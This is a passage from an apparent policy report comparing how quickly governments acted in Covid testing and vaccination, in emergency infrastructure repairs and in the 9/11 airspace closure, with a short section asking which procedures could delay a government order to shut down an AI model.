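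This rule was not the only cause of the delay, since the response was modest when the FDA relaxed it. Seven laboratories signed up in the first week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. Many developers could not get patient samples to check their tests against, and most did not have good access to them until mid or late March. Of the 226 developers in the inspector general's survey who tried to get such material, 77% had difficulty. Still, seven public health laboratories were using the federal kit on 21 February, so even a weak response a month earlier might have doubled the number of laboratories running tests, though not necessarily the number of tests.

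Supplying more kits was not enough either. According to the inspector general, manufacturers released more than a million tests under the CDC's authorisation in the first week of March and more than five million in the second, but laboratories had run only about 60,000 by the 17th. Some laboratories were short of other supplies and trained staff. The CDC had also insisted for weeks on testing only people who had travelled to an affected area or met a known patient, which kept the counts low and made the outbreak look smaller than it was.

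The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, defended its caution by arguing that wildly inaccurate results would be worse than no tests. The FDA's experience with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, partly supports him. In March it let companies sell them without authorisation, some poor ones reached the market, and in May it began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation. South Korea, however, managed to check its tests quickly. It compared each kit with a known method before approval, and *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* reports that more than 100 laboratories then cross-checked early results. Those checks took only days because the government had organised them in advance.

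### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the United States announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. That was less than 1% of the $2 trillion in emergency aid that Congress had approved in March.

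Companies normally develop a vaccine one step at a time, because each step is expensive and most candidates fail. They test it on animals, then on a few dozen healthy volunteers (phase 1), then on up to several hundred people (phase 2), and then on thousands (phase 3). Only near the end do they pay for large-scale production. Warp Speed and the companies it backed changed the order of this work:

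- They overlapped the trials. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. One said it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 results before moving on, and this time it took three weeks.
- They reused earlier evidence. At least half the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies, relying on data from other vaccines built in the same way or running the studies at the same time.
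- They manufactured during the trials. In some cases the government carried the financial risk, so that doses would be ready if the vaccine worked and worthless if it didn't.
- They backed six candidates using several different technologies, so that one failure would not sink the programme.

The government also ordered vaccines before any had been authorised in the United States. According to GAO, it signed production contracts with the six companies between July and November 2020. The first authorisation came in December.

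A little algebra shows why this was sensible. Suppose early production costs *C*, the vaccine has a probability *p* of working, and starting early saves *D* days, each worth *H*. If the vaccine works, the government would have paid *C* sooner or later anyway, so it loses money only if the vaccine fails. Starting early is the better choice when

*p* × *D* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If a vaccine has a 20% chance of success, and producing it early risks $1 billion to save 90 days, early production pays when each day saved is worth more than about $44 million. These inputs are invented, but the March aid package alone came to more than $5 billion a day when spread over a year.

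Americans received their first vaccinations on 14 December, seven months after Warp Speed was announced. The programme was only partly responsible for that speed, since the first trials had begun by the end of March and researchers had a head start from years of work on MERS vaccines. *COVID-19 Vaccine Development and Rollout in Historical Perspective* (Glassman, Kenny and Yang, 2022), a study for the Center for Global Development, reports that the average postwar vaccine takes 10 to 15 years from conception to licence and that the previous record was four years, for mumps.

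The CDC's test and the vaccines were both developed in a rush, but the risks were different. Operation Warp Speed mostly risked money. It kept the large trials, which found both authorised vaccines about 95% effective, and regulators waited for about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose. The CDC saved time by sending out test kits before it had finished checking them, at the risk that they wouldn't work.

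Money could not remove every bottleneck. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million. Factories that could put vaccine into sterile vials were scarce, and one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. The government used the Defense Production Act to put 18 supply contracts ahead of suppliers' other orders. It also sped up visas for foreign technicians and asked for 16 defence staff to do quality control at two plants.

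### Getting the doses into people

The United States planned to give 20 million people a first dose by the end of 2020. Popular Science's *Vaccines conquered smallpox and polio, but COVID-19 looks like a tougher battle* reported in January that it had reached slightly more than 3 million. That is about 170,000 people a day, a third of the average pace of the 1976 swine flu programme, though the swine flu figure covers eleven weeks and the Covid-19 figure only the first two and a half.

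Meeting the target would have taken about 1.1 million vaccinations a day from the first day. The country was giving more than three million doses a day by mid-April 2021, but it could not reach the required rate in the first fortnight, when hospitals were short of staff and most people were not yet eligible.

Popular Science blames bureaucracy, technical problems and distrust of the vaccine for the slow rollout. About a quarter of Americans were hesitant in December, which can't explain why 99% were still unvaccinated at the end of the month. Distrust mattered more among the few who were eligible. In Los Angeles County, between 20% and 40% of hospital staff refused the vaccine, and priority rules like New York's meant that clinics could not simply give those doses to anyone who wanted them.

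Britain's rollout was faster at first partly because it approved a vaccine first. It started on 8 December, six days before the United States, through a national health service that already had a record of nearly every patient. At the end of the month it decided to extend the gap between doses to up to twelve weeks, so that more people could get a first dose. Israel started after both countries but had reached more than a tenth of its population by New Year's Day. It is small, it had secured a large early supply, and every resident belongs to one of four health funds, which hold digital records and run their own clinics. The funds already knew whom to call in, while the United States had no comparable list.

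Glassman and colleagues, however, conclude that the Covid-19 rollout was the fastest on record in high- and middle-income countries. Earlier vaccines that reached 20% of their target population worldwide took an average of 36 years to do so. Covid-19 vaccines reached 20% in just under eight months and 40% three months later. By the end of 2021, countries had given about 8.47 billion doses.

The 36-year average is a weak standard for an emergency, because most of those programmes were routine vaccinations of children and many began before poor countries had the clinics to deliver them. Polio vaccination in the United States is a better comparison, since the public was frightened and the vaccine was new. The government licensed the vaccine in April 1955, and by August doctors had given about four million doses. The programme had no federal distribution plan, and a faulty batch containing live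 virus killed 11 people. Covid-19 vaccination reached three million people in its first 18 days, which was disappointing but still far faster than the polio programme.

Vaccines reached the poorest countries more slowly. When Glassman and colleagues wrote, 6.6% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were fully vaccinated, compared with more than 58% in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had delivered 767 million doses by the end of 2021, against a goal of two billion. Rich countries and those with vaccine factories had kept most of the early supply. Many of the doses in middle-income countries were of less effective vaccines.

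### What a week cost in Britain

Britain was quick to approve a vaccine but slow to restrict contact between people. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late". According to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), February 2020 was "a lost month" in which the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the emergency committee and government activity slowed over the school holiday.

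By 13 March it was clear that infections were several times higher than officials had thought. The government advised people to keep their distance and to isolate if they had symptoms on 16 March, and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry says the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that, according to modelling, this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the total. It also thinks earlier advice might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary. In the doubling model used for AI incidents, a 48% reduction is equivalent to acting slightly less than one doubling earlier.

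The 23,000 figure soon drew objections. Humpherson (2026), writing for Britain's statistics regulator, complained that the Inquiry's executive summary overstated the number's certainty by saying modelling had "established" it. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, whose team at Imperial College London produced the model, that the model had both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March starting a week earlier. The summary had credited the whole effect to the lockdown. Connah (2026), replying for the Inquiry, accepted that "established" was too definitive, but said the model only illustrated a finding that rested on all the evidence. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reported that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further and accused the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as fact.

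Some critics doubt that the lockdown did much. Wood, Wit and colleagues point out that deaths had peaked by 10 April, 18 days after the lockdown began and earlier than the government expected. If people who died had typically caught the virus more than 18 days before they died, infections were already falling when the lockdown started. Simmons, writing in *The Spectator* during the hearings, added that people were taking their own precautions and that deaths in Sweden, which never had a similar lockdown, followed a nearly identical curve.

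These are good reasons to doubt that delaying the lockdown caused 23,000 deaths, but weaker evidence that the delay did little harm. If voluntary measures turned the epidemic around, starting them a week earlier would also have saved lives, and the earlier start in the model included them. Starting all the measures earlier would probably have had a large effect, but nobody knows its size to the nearest thousand, and it is even harder to separate the effect of advice from that of compulsion.

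The Inquiry's account of the autumn is better evidence of slow decisions, because by then governments had far more tests and had already been through one wave. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" began on 23 October. In England, the Inquiry thinks a short lockdown in late September or early October might have prevented the one that began on 5 November. Scotland acted sooner, with strict local measures, and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

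### Where each country lost time

| Stage | US testing | South Korean testing | US vaccines | UK's first lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | first case 20 January 2020 | first case 20 January | threat known in January | limited testing hid the spread |
| Diagnosis | genome public 11 January | genome public 11 January | genome public 11 January | scale clear by 13 March |
| Decision | 29 February, to let other laboratories start | by 27 January, to use private companies | Warp Speed announced 15 May | advice on 16 March, lockdown on 23 March |
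| Legal authority | emergency rules restricted other laboratories until 29 February | existing procedure, first approval 4 February | first authorisation in December | regulations in force 26 March |
| Execution | about 60,000 tests by mid-March | private testing from 7 February, over 290,000 people by mid-March | first vaccinations 14 December, 3 million people by year's end | deaths peaked by 10 April |
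| Verification | laboratories found the fault within days, but the FDA learned its extent on 21 February | proficiency tests before, cross-checks after | large trials, then safety monitoring | counts of deaths and hospital patients |

The United States opened testing to other laboratories 33 days after South Korea brought in its companies. It lost that time partly because the CDC executed its plan badly and emergency rules kept alternatives out. The FDA also took 11 days to learn how few laboratories had a working test, because it normally dealt with test makers rather than users. With vaccines, the federal government decided early and paid to shorten the later stages, but it lost weeks at the end of the rollout, when it depended on states and hospitals.

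After delays in 2015, South Korea lost little time at any stage in 2020. Britain lost most of its time detecting the threat and deciding how to respond. Its lockdown regulations took effect three days after Johnson announced them, so better emergency powers could have saved at most three days. The Inquiry thinks the announcement should have come a week earlier.

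## How procedure accumulates, and the Interstate 95 repair that set it aside

On 11 June 2023 a tanker truck carrying gasoline crashed and caught fire beneath Interstate 95 in northeast Philadelphia, killing the driver. The fire brought down the northbound side of a bridge and left the southbound side unsafe. Nearly 160,000 vehicles a day used the road. The head of the Federal Highway Administration expected repairs to take "single-digit months", according to KYW Newsradio's *Gov. Shapiro issues disaster declaration for I-95 collapse* (2023). Traffic was running again after 12 days.

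This repair only partly supports the claim that rules cause most delays, though people who want governments to build faster often cite it as proof. Pennsylvania did skip steps that could have taken months, but it also had contractors working nearby, chose a temporary road, and never faced the federal review that delays many larger projects.

### What Pennsylvania skipped

Governor Josh Shapiro signed a proclamation of disaster emergency the day after the fire. It made $7 million available at once and waived bidding and contracting procedures, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Proclamation of Disaster Emergency*. The state used it, and the attention the disaster attracted, to shorten the usual process in several ways:

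- It hired contractors within days, without a competition.
- It suspended any state rule on the conduct of business that would "prevent, hinder, or delay necessary action".
- It issued environmental permits in days that would normally take months, according to IFP's *Can I-95's Repairs Teach Us to Build Faster?* (2023), an article from a US think tank that favours faster building.
- It moved decisions to the site. The state's transport secretary, Mike Carroll, practically lived in a trailer there, so nobody had to wait for headquarters to approve anything.

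The suspension clause Shapiro used for the Interstate 95 repair seems to be standard wording that Pennsylvania keeps ready for any disaster, so his lawyers did not have to write it from scratch. A January 2026 proclamation from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office has almost the same wording.

A governor can't waive federal laws such as the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects they fund or approve. According to IFP, the repair avoided this review because crews stayed within the highway's existing strip of land. Some state procedure still applied. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lt. Gov. Austin Davis Leads Pennsylvania Emergency Management Council Meeting* (2023) reports that the council held a mandatory review of the proclamation on 13 June, when the emergency powers were already in force. Engineers also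 kept their safety standards. Michael Chajes, an engineering professor who was not involved, said in PBS's *Stretch of I-95 in Philadelphia reopens 12 days after overpass collapse* that temporary structures have to meet the same standards as permanent ones.

### Who did the work, and what remained

One contractor had equipment at the site on the day of the fire, before any proclamation. The state picked two firms already working for it nearby, according to *How Philadelphia I-95 Span Destroyed by Fire Reopened in Just 12 Days* in the construction trade magazine ENR. C. Abbonizio demolished the old bridge in four days. Buckley & Company, which had repaired the same highway after a tyre fire in 1996, moved people and machines from three other jobs. More than 200 union workers worked around the clock in 12-hour shifts.

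In those 12 days, crews filled the gap with 8,000 cubic yards of lightweight recycled glass, held it in place with ready-made concrete panels, and paved over it without rebuilding the bridge. Ordinary fill might have damaged two sewer lines under the road. A Buckley engineer said the panels alone saved weeks, because crews would normally pour the concrete on site. When rain threatened the paving, a racetrack lent the state a truck-mounted jet engine to dry the surface.

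The permanent bridge took much longer. Crews rebuilt the outer lanes while traffic used the temporary road in the middle, moved the traffic outwards in November, and then rebuilt the centre. *After Reopening I-95 in Just 12 Days* (2024), from PennDOT, the state transport department, dates the opening of all lanes to 24 May 2024, 348 days after the fire. In KYW Newsradio's *PennDOT fully reopens rebuilt I-95 bridge after fatal crash at Cottman Avenue*, Buckley's president called it a two-year job done in one. If that's right, the emergency methods roughly halved the time for the permanent repair, a much smaller gain than reopening the road in 12 days when the forecast was months. The job cost $20 million, and because there was no competition, nobody knows whether another firm would have charged less.

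The governor's emergency powers were due to expire long before the work ended. Under a constitutional amendment that voters approved in 2021, after disputes over pandemic restrictions, a disaster proclamation lasts 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The temporary road opened on day 11, within that limit. The state needed extensions for the rest of the work, partly to keep its claim to federal emergency money, and the state House voted for a third in December 2023, according to WDIY's *Disaster Proclamation Extended to Allow Continued I-95 Work* (2023).

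### Minneapolis kept most of its rules

On 1 August 2007 the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi during the evening rush hour and killed 13 people. Under the normal process, construction of a replacement might not have started for up to five years, according to Vested's *How the Minnesota Department of Transportation Turned the 1-35 Bridge Tragedy* (2022), an admiring case study. Minnesota awarded a contract 68 days after the collapse and opened the new bridge 414 days after it.

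Minnesota replaced its collapsed bridge without any environmental waiver. The Federal Highway Administration's *Meeting Environmental Requirements After a Bridge Collapse* (2008) found that agencies issued most approvals within three weeks. Minnesota kept the new bridge on the old route with the same traffic capacity, so the project qualified for a categorical exclusion, NEPA's short procedure for work with little environmental effect. Agencies already had maps of archaeological sites, and an employee of the natural resources department worked in the transport department's environmental office. The city's park board let builders use its land on a verbal agreement. One review of the effects on a historic railway district and parkland took three weeks instead of the usual several months.

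The contract shows how rules pile up. In 1954 Minnesota's Supreme Court said that public bidding existed to take discretion away from officials and so avoid "fraud, favoritism, and undue influence". Officials concluded that the lowest bid should win. In 2001 the legislature let them consider quality too, and hire one team to both design and build a project so that construction could start before the drawings were finished. But to prevent abuse of this new discretion, the legislature required them to publish every criterion and its weight in advance.

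The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2007) describes the formula that Minnesota used for I-35W:

adjusted bid = (price + days × $200,000) ÷ technical score.

The lowest adjusted bid won. Flatiron and Manson, the winning team, asked for $233.8 million and 437 days, while C.S. McCrossan asked for $176.9 million and 367 days. Flatiron's technical score of 91.47, against McCrossan's 65.91, brought its adjusted bid down to $3.51 million, below McCrossan's $3.80 million. Much of Flatiron's technical advantage came from aesthetics, public relations and extra design features. Although Minnesota was in a hurry, it hired the most expensive team, which was also tied for slowest. The state estimated that the closure cost motorists $400,000 a day, twice the rate in the formula, but Flatiron would still have won at the higher rate.

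The inspector general found the award lawful. The builders finished about three months early and earned a $25 million bonus, according to Claims Journal (2008). Two construction executives had sued over the selection, but a judge refused to stop the work and the state's top court declined to hear an appeal (MPR News, *Supreme Court won't hear appeal of 35W bridge bid award*, 2007). The litigation lasted until October 2010, two years after the bridge opened. It didn't delay the project, because no judge halted the work and officials didn't slow down for fear that one would.

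### Germany's floating gas terminal

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It opened its first at Wilhelmshaven on 17 December that year. IENE's *Germany Inaugurates First New LNG Terminal* reports that workers completed the pier, pipelines and power lines in 194 days. It attributes the speed to exceptions in the permitting process and the decision to skip an environmental impact assessment.

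The exceptions came from the LNG Acceleration Act, *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2022). According to Holznagel in *Die Beschleunigung des LNG-Ausbaus*, developers no longer had to prove that each project was needed, and officials could skip the environmental assessment if that would help relieve a gas crisis. The public also had less chance to take part, and for one type of permit, the authorities had to display the plans for a week instead of a month.

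But the Act is dated 24 May and took effect on 1 June. Workers had already driven the first pile on 5 May, according to Niedersachsen Ports' *First German LNG Terminal to Open in Wilhelmshaven*, so the Act can't explain the early start, although an expected change in the law may have encouraged it. There was still plenty of paperwork, with more than 3,500 pages of applications according to *First German LNG Terminal to Open in Wilhelmshaven* from OGE, the pipeline company. The site already had port facilities, and its owner had previously studied building a terminal there. Germany also chartered a ship, built in 2018, to turn the liquid back into gas, much as Philadelphia used factory-made panels.

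The critics' main complaint, which the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe still makes in *Widersprüche der deutschen LNG-Politik* (2026), is that no environmental assessment took place at any of the floating terminals. Ziehm (2023), a legal opinion published by the group, argued that the Act largely violated European law and that early permission to build risked unlawful construction that would be hard to undo. Germany's Federal Administrative Court has rejected parts of the critics' case. It ruled in 2023 that skipping the assessment for a connecting pipeline was compatible with European law, and in 2024 it upheld the one-week display, as Bayerischer Landkreistag's *Urteil des Bundesverwaltungsgerichts zur Genehmigung einer LNG-Anlage* (2025) describes. Those rulings settled whether the shortcuts were legal but did not establish what an assessment would have found.

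| Stage | I-95, Philadelphia | I-35W, Minneapolis | Wilhelmshaven terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | immediate, 11 June 2023 | immediate, 1 August 2007 | Russia's invasion, February 2022 |
| Diagnosis | damage clear the same day | cause still undetermined in August 2008 | risk to gas supply clear within weeks |
| Decision | demolition began at once, temporary road chosen within days | rebuilding method chosen the next day | planning under way by March |
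| Legal authority | proclamation after 1 day | most permits within 3 weeks, contract after 68 days | new Act in force 1 June |
| Execution | 12 days for a temporary road, 348 for the bridge | 414 days from collapse to opening | 226 days from first pile to opening |
| Verification | normal engineering standards | audit of the award by December 2007 | court rulings in 2023 and 2024 |

### Why the steps pile up

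Most of the rules in these cases were responses to earlier failures or fears. Minnesota's bidding rules were meant to prevent corruption, and Pennsylvania's 21-day limit followed a fight over emergency powers. The law protecting parkland, which applied to I-35W, dates from 1966, when highway builders were running roads through city parks and neighbourhoods.

Courts have also added to the procedure. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a highway through a park in Memphis, the US Supreme Court told judges to examine the full record behind an official's decision. Agencies that expect this have good reason to write everything down. IFP describes the plan to charge drivers for entering central Manhattan, which New York's legislature approved in 2019. The city's transit agency spent three years on a 4,007-page environmental review, and opponents threatened to sue,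 saying it wasn't thorough enough. Drivers began paying in January 2025, although about five months of the wait came from the governor's decision to pause the plan. Later that year the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies on environmental reviews. Officials may still write long reviews for some time, because an agency that loses in court over a short one has to start again.

Removing a rule is harder than adding one. Germany set most of the core sections of its Acceleration Act to expire on 30 June 2025, but the ordinary procedures they replaced had no expiry date.

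Four American writers explain this accumulation differently. The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), blamed organised interests. A small group such as a trade association can organise easily because each member gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. In a stable country these "distributional coalitions" multiply over decades. They bargain slowly, complicate regulation and resist changes that threaten their share. Olson thought this helped explain why Britain grew slowly after the Second World War, while West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship, defeat and occupation had broken up such groups, grew quickly. However, countries recovering from ruin tend to grow fast anyway. Olson's theory would also count the Philadelphia unions among the obstacles, but they worked through the night and over Father's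 Day weekend to repair Interstate 95.

The political scientist Steven Teles put more weight on how legislatures work. In *Kludgeocracy in America* (2013) he borrowed the programmers' word "kludge", meaning a clumsy patch that gets a broken system running again. A bill in Congress must pass many committees and votes, which Teles compared to toll booths where whoever is in charge can demand an exception or a favour. Adding a patch is therefore easier than replacing a programme, and contractors lobby to keep the complexity they profit from. Minnesota's 2001 law fits his account well, because it left low bidding in place and added a second route with its own paperwork.

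Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, addressed *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) to fellow lawyers, who tend to defend procedure because they believe it makes agencies legitimate and keeps them from serving special interests. Bagley answered that people also judge a government by whether it gets things done. He added that companies with lawyers are better placed than ordinary citizens to use hearings, comments and lawsuits, so procedure can help the interests it was supposed to restrain. He wanted defenders of procedure to consider the drawbacks of each step, but he did not want to abolish procedure.

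In *Recoding America* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America, argues that officials get into trouble more often for breaking a process than for a bad result, so each level reads the rules more strictly than the one above. She has called this a "cascade of rigidity". Rules also build up inside computer systems and job manuals. They had built up so much at California's unemployment office that a claims worker she met there still described himself as the new guy after 17 years.

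Pahlka's explanation fits Minnesota best. The faster contracting method had been legal for six years, but the state had used it only six times because staff were accustomed to the old one. Repealing a rule may therefore change little if officials are afraid to use their new freedom.

### How long the steps take

In *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow used spending and mileage records for each state to calculate what the United States paid per mile of new interstate from 1956 to 1993. After inflation, the cost per mile more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Rising incomes statistically account for about half of the increase, perhaps because richer people demand quieter and better roads. Difficult terrain, wages and the price of materials don't explain it. The timing also fits what Brooks and Liscow call "citizen voice", the new laws and court rulings around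 1970 that gave residents more influence. They call this evidence suggestive. It also concerns only cost, and highways that cost more don't necessarily take longer to build.

Durations are easier to measure, though the figures come from very different samples:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Full federal environmental impact statement | 4.5 years on average, median 3.5 | 1,276 statements, 2010–2018, White House Council on Environmental Quality |
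| Hiring a federal employee | about 101 days | fiscal year 2023, Office of Personnel Management |
| Choosing a design-build contractor in Minnesota | 6 to 12 months | projects before I-35W, from Vested |
| Awarding a US weapons contract | under a month to over 4 years | 129 contracts, GAO, 2018 |
| Making a federal rule | about 4 years on average, range 1 to 14 | 16 rules, GAO, 2009 |
| Making a federal workplace-safety standard | over 7 years on average | 58 standards, 1981–2010, GAO, 2012 |

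GAO chose its 16 rules as case studies, so their average may not apply to rules in general. The environmental figures run from an agency's first notice to its final decision, and include time when a project was waiting for money or its sponsor had lost interest. They are also getting old, since Congress set a two-year limit in 2023 and the council later put the median for statements finished in 2024 at a little over two years. About 95% of federal environmental decisions, including the one for I-35W, use a categorical exclusion, so few projects need a full statement.

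### What the steps protect

Britain skipped competitive bidding when it bought protective equipment in 2020. The government set up a priority lane for offers that came through ministers, members of parliament and senior officials. According to the National Audit Office, about one in ten suppliers in that lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. The High Court ruled in 2022 that this preferential treatment was unlawful. Officials needed some way to choose among offers, with nearly 15,000 outside the lane alone, but the priority lane was the kind of favouritism that Minnesota's judges had worried about in 1954.

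Checks also catch mistakes. The CDC's failed Covid-19 test went out before the agency had finished quality control. Procedure can also protect people who would otherwise have little say. In the 1950s and 1960s, highway builders built Interstate 94 through Rondo, the centre of Black life in St Paul, and destroyed hundreds of homes. The residents had little power to stop them, though a hearing could not guarantee a different route.

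Public consent need not take years. Minnesota held open meetings within weeks of the collapse, and the winning builders let people vote on features such as the bridge's colour and lighting. Officials can also postpone some checks, as with the audit of the I-35W contract. This works well for a contract, because a court can award damages, but less well for a gas terminal, where the harm to the seabed may be permanent by the time a court finds a violation.

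### Thin staffing causes delay too

The Federal Highway Administration's study lists seven common causes of delay in highway projects. Four of them disappeared after most of the bridge collapses it examined: low priority or lack of money, local controversy, opposition, and weak political support. Everyone put the bridge first, and nobody wanted to be blamed for delaying it. An agency can't give every project that priority.

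Agencies can fall behind when many emergencies arrive together, as the Coast Guard did after Hurricane Katrina. Florida was about to collect a Coast Guard permit for a bridge that an earlier hurricane had destroyed when Katrina closed the New Orleans office handling it and created a huge backlog. The permit took several more months, even though the law hadn't changed. An AI incident that hit hundreds of hospitals at once might look more like Katrina than like I-95, with hospitals everywhere needing the same few specialists.

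Ordinary work shows the same effect. Liscow, William Nober and Cailin Slattery surveyed highway officials and contractors across the United States for *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2023), and found that states with more transport staff per resident tended to pay less for similar work. Better-run states might both employ more staff and pay less, so the correlation doesn't prove that hiring would cut costs. Shapiro says in the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *ICYMI* (2023) that his administration set a deadline for each of its 2,400 permits and licences, and that the wait for one business licence fell from as much as eight weeks to two days. He has an interest in reporting success, but if his account is accurate, applications had spent much of that wait in a queue.

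### Which steps could delay a shutdown

Most of these procedures would not apply to an order telling one company to stop running an AI model. The government wouldn't need land, an environmental review or a construction contract. It normally wouldn't need to make a rule either, because an order to a single company is a different kind of legal act. When a US agency needs a rule, it can skip the usual public notice if it has "good cause". GAO found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without prior notice, using this or another exception.

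A shutdown order would still need a legal power, an official willing to sign it, and some way for the company to object, though sometimes the objection can come afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could seize food it considered rotten and give the owner a hearing later. Bank regulators work in a similar way. They had the power, the staff and a routine for closing banks, so in March 2023 they were able to close Silicon Valley Bank the day after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion.

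Defensive paperwork is the procedure most likely to slow such an order, because government lawyers who expect a lawsuit may want a thorough written record before anyone signs. If the harm were doubling every few hours, even two days of drafting would allow much more of it. A judge could also suspend the order after it took effect, though the I-35W judge declined to do so.

Hiring and contracting rules could indirectly delay a shutdown if the government lacked people who understood the AI system. It could not wait 101 days to hire someone, so it would need experts who were already on staff or under contract, as Pennsylvania's builders were.

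Repairing the damage would require many more of the slow steps. Replacing computers in hundreds of hospitals could require bids, hiring and funding votes over months. Emergency authority could shorten some of that work, but a 21-day power like Pennsylvania's would expire early in the repairs, and the legislature would have to keep renewing it after public attention had moved on.

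## Closing United States airspace on 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 terrorists hijacked four airliners in the eastern United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon. During the attack the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, ordered every civilian aircraft to land. About two and a half hours later the airspace over the 48 mainland states was clear of civilian aircraft.

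The closure is probably the best example of a state stopping a large running system within hours. But the order worked only on pilots who were willing to obey it. The fourth hijacked plane flew on towards Washington and crashed in Pennsylvania when its passengers fought back. The military, which was supposed to deal with hijacked planes, learned of most of them too late.

### From the first sign to the order to land

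According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, the first sign of trouble came at 8:14, when American Airlines Flight 11 did not respond to an instruction to climb. Seven minutes later its transponder, the device that broadcasts a plane's identity and altitude, stopped transmitting. Controllers sometimes lose contact with a plane for harmless reasons, so they followed the routine for a broken radio. Just before 8:25 a hijacker's announcement came over the controllers' frequency, and the controller realised the plane had been hijacked.

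The hijacker had begun with the words "We have some planes", but the controller couldn't make them out. A manager sent someone to listen to the tape, but that person reported the plural "planes" only around 9:03, as the second plane hit the World Trade Center. Controllers had taken about 11 minutes to detect a hijacking and another 38 to learn that it was part of a larger attack.

The decision to stop flying then spread outwards in steps, which the FAA's own timeline records:

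- 9:04: Boston's control centre stopped departures from its airports.
- 9:06: the FAA stopped departures across the Northeast for flights to or through New York's airspace.
- 9:08: it extended that ban to airports nationwide.
- 9:25: it stopped all civilian departures, whatever their destination. This was the national ground stop.
- 9:45: it ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport as soon as practical.

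The Commission puts the last order at 9:42, when the FAA's Command Center in Virginia learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. The ground stop came after all four hijacked planes had taken off, the last at 8:42, though it might have prevented a fifth hijacking if anyone had planned one.

Benedict Sliney, the manager who gave both national orders, testified to the 9/11 Commission (2004) that he would have acted much sooner if anyone had suggested that a hijacker could fly the plane. An FBI supervisor in Minneapolis had raised that possibility two weeks before the attacks, about a man already under arrest. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy administrator, testified that he never received the warning.

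At 9:07 Boston's controllers asked the Command Center for a much smaller measure, a warning to pilots to secure their cockpits. The Commission found no evidence that the Command Center sent one, and Sliney said the request never reached him. A United Airlines dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, began warning his 16 flights on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached the fourth plane, United 93, about four minutes before the hijackers attacked, and the puzzled captain asked him to confirm it. A prompt nationwide warning might have given the crew another quarter of an hour.

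### Checking the numbers

Early counts of the aircraft in the air ranged from 4,300 to 4,873, according to the trade magazine AIN (2007), and the FAA later settled on 4,546. Levin (2002), in *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement*, counted about 3,300 commercial and 1,200 private planes that US and Canadian authorities ordered to land. The usual figure of 4,500 seems sound, but the FAA's timeline applies it only to planes on instrument flight plans, so it probably leaves out some small planes whose pilots were navigating by sight.

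On a normal day controllers redirect about 20 planes an hour to a different destination. Levin reports that they redirected more than 1,100 in the first 15 minutes after the order, and that almost three quarters of the planes landed within an hour. That is about 56 landings a minute. The rest took another hour and a half, at about 12 a minute.

Sources disagree about when the last plane landed. According to the FAA's timeline, the sky over the mainland was clear at 12:15 p.m. Belger testified that it was 12:16, and *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), which is based on FAA records in the National Archives, gives the same time. But AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) reported that the last airliner landed at 2:07 p.m. The FAA's time is better documented. If AIN was right, clearing the airspace took four hours and 22 minutes instead of two and a half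 hours, which would still be very fast.

The FAA was also lucky that the weather was good almost everywhere and that most of the West Coast's morning flights had not yet left. Levin writes that 7,500 aircraft could have been in the air by late afternoon.

### Why an unrehearsed order worked

The government had grounded civilian aircraft in 1960, 1961 and 1962, for between five and 12 hours each time, so that the air force could practise against mock Soviet bombers. Airlines had more than two months' notice of the largest exercise. A 1971 plan set out how to ground civilian aircraft in a real emergency, but AIN thought FAA officials in 2001 were probably unaware of it. The officials reinvented much of the plan.

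They could improvise because they were extending something they already did. Managers order local ground stops every day, usually for bad weather, and Sliney described the national one as a difference of scope. (The FAA used the remedy again in January 2023, after a computer failure. A former official quoted by Snopes (2023) called it the first nationwide stop since 2001.)

The FAA also had a single network of 17,500 controllers who were already talking to the pilots. Airlines could reach their own crews by radio and data link, and their trade association had staff a few feet from the managers at the Command Center. Every pilot knew how to land, and every plane would have had to land within hours anyway. Many flights continued to their planned destinations, and Southwest Airlines had to divert only three aircraft. Canadian airports took in 252 jets from Europe and Asia, by Levin's count.

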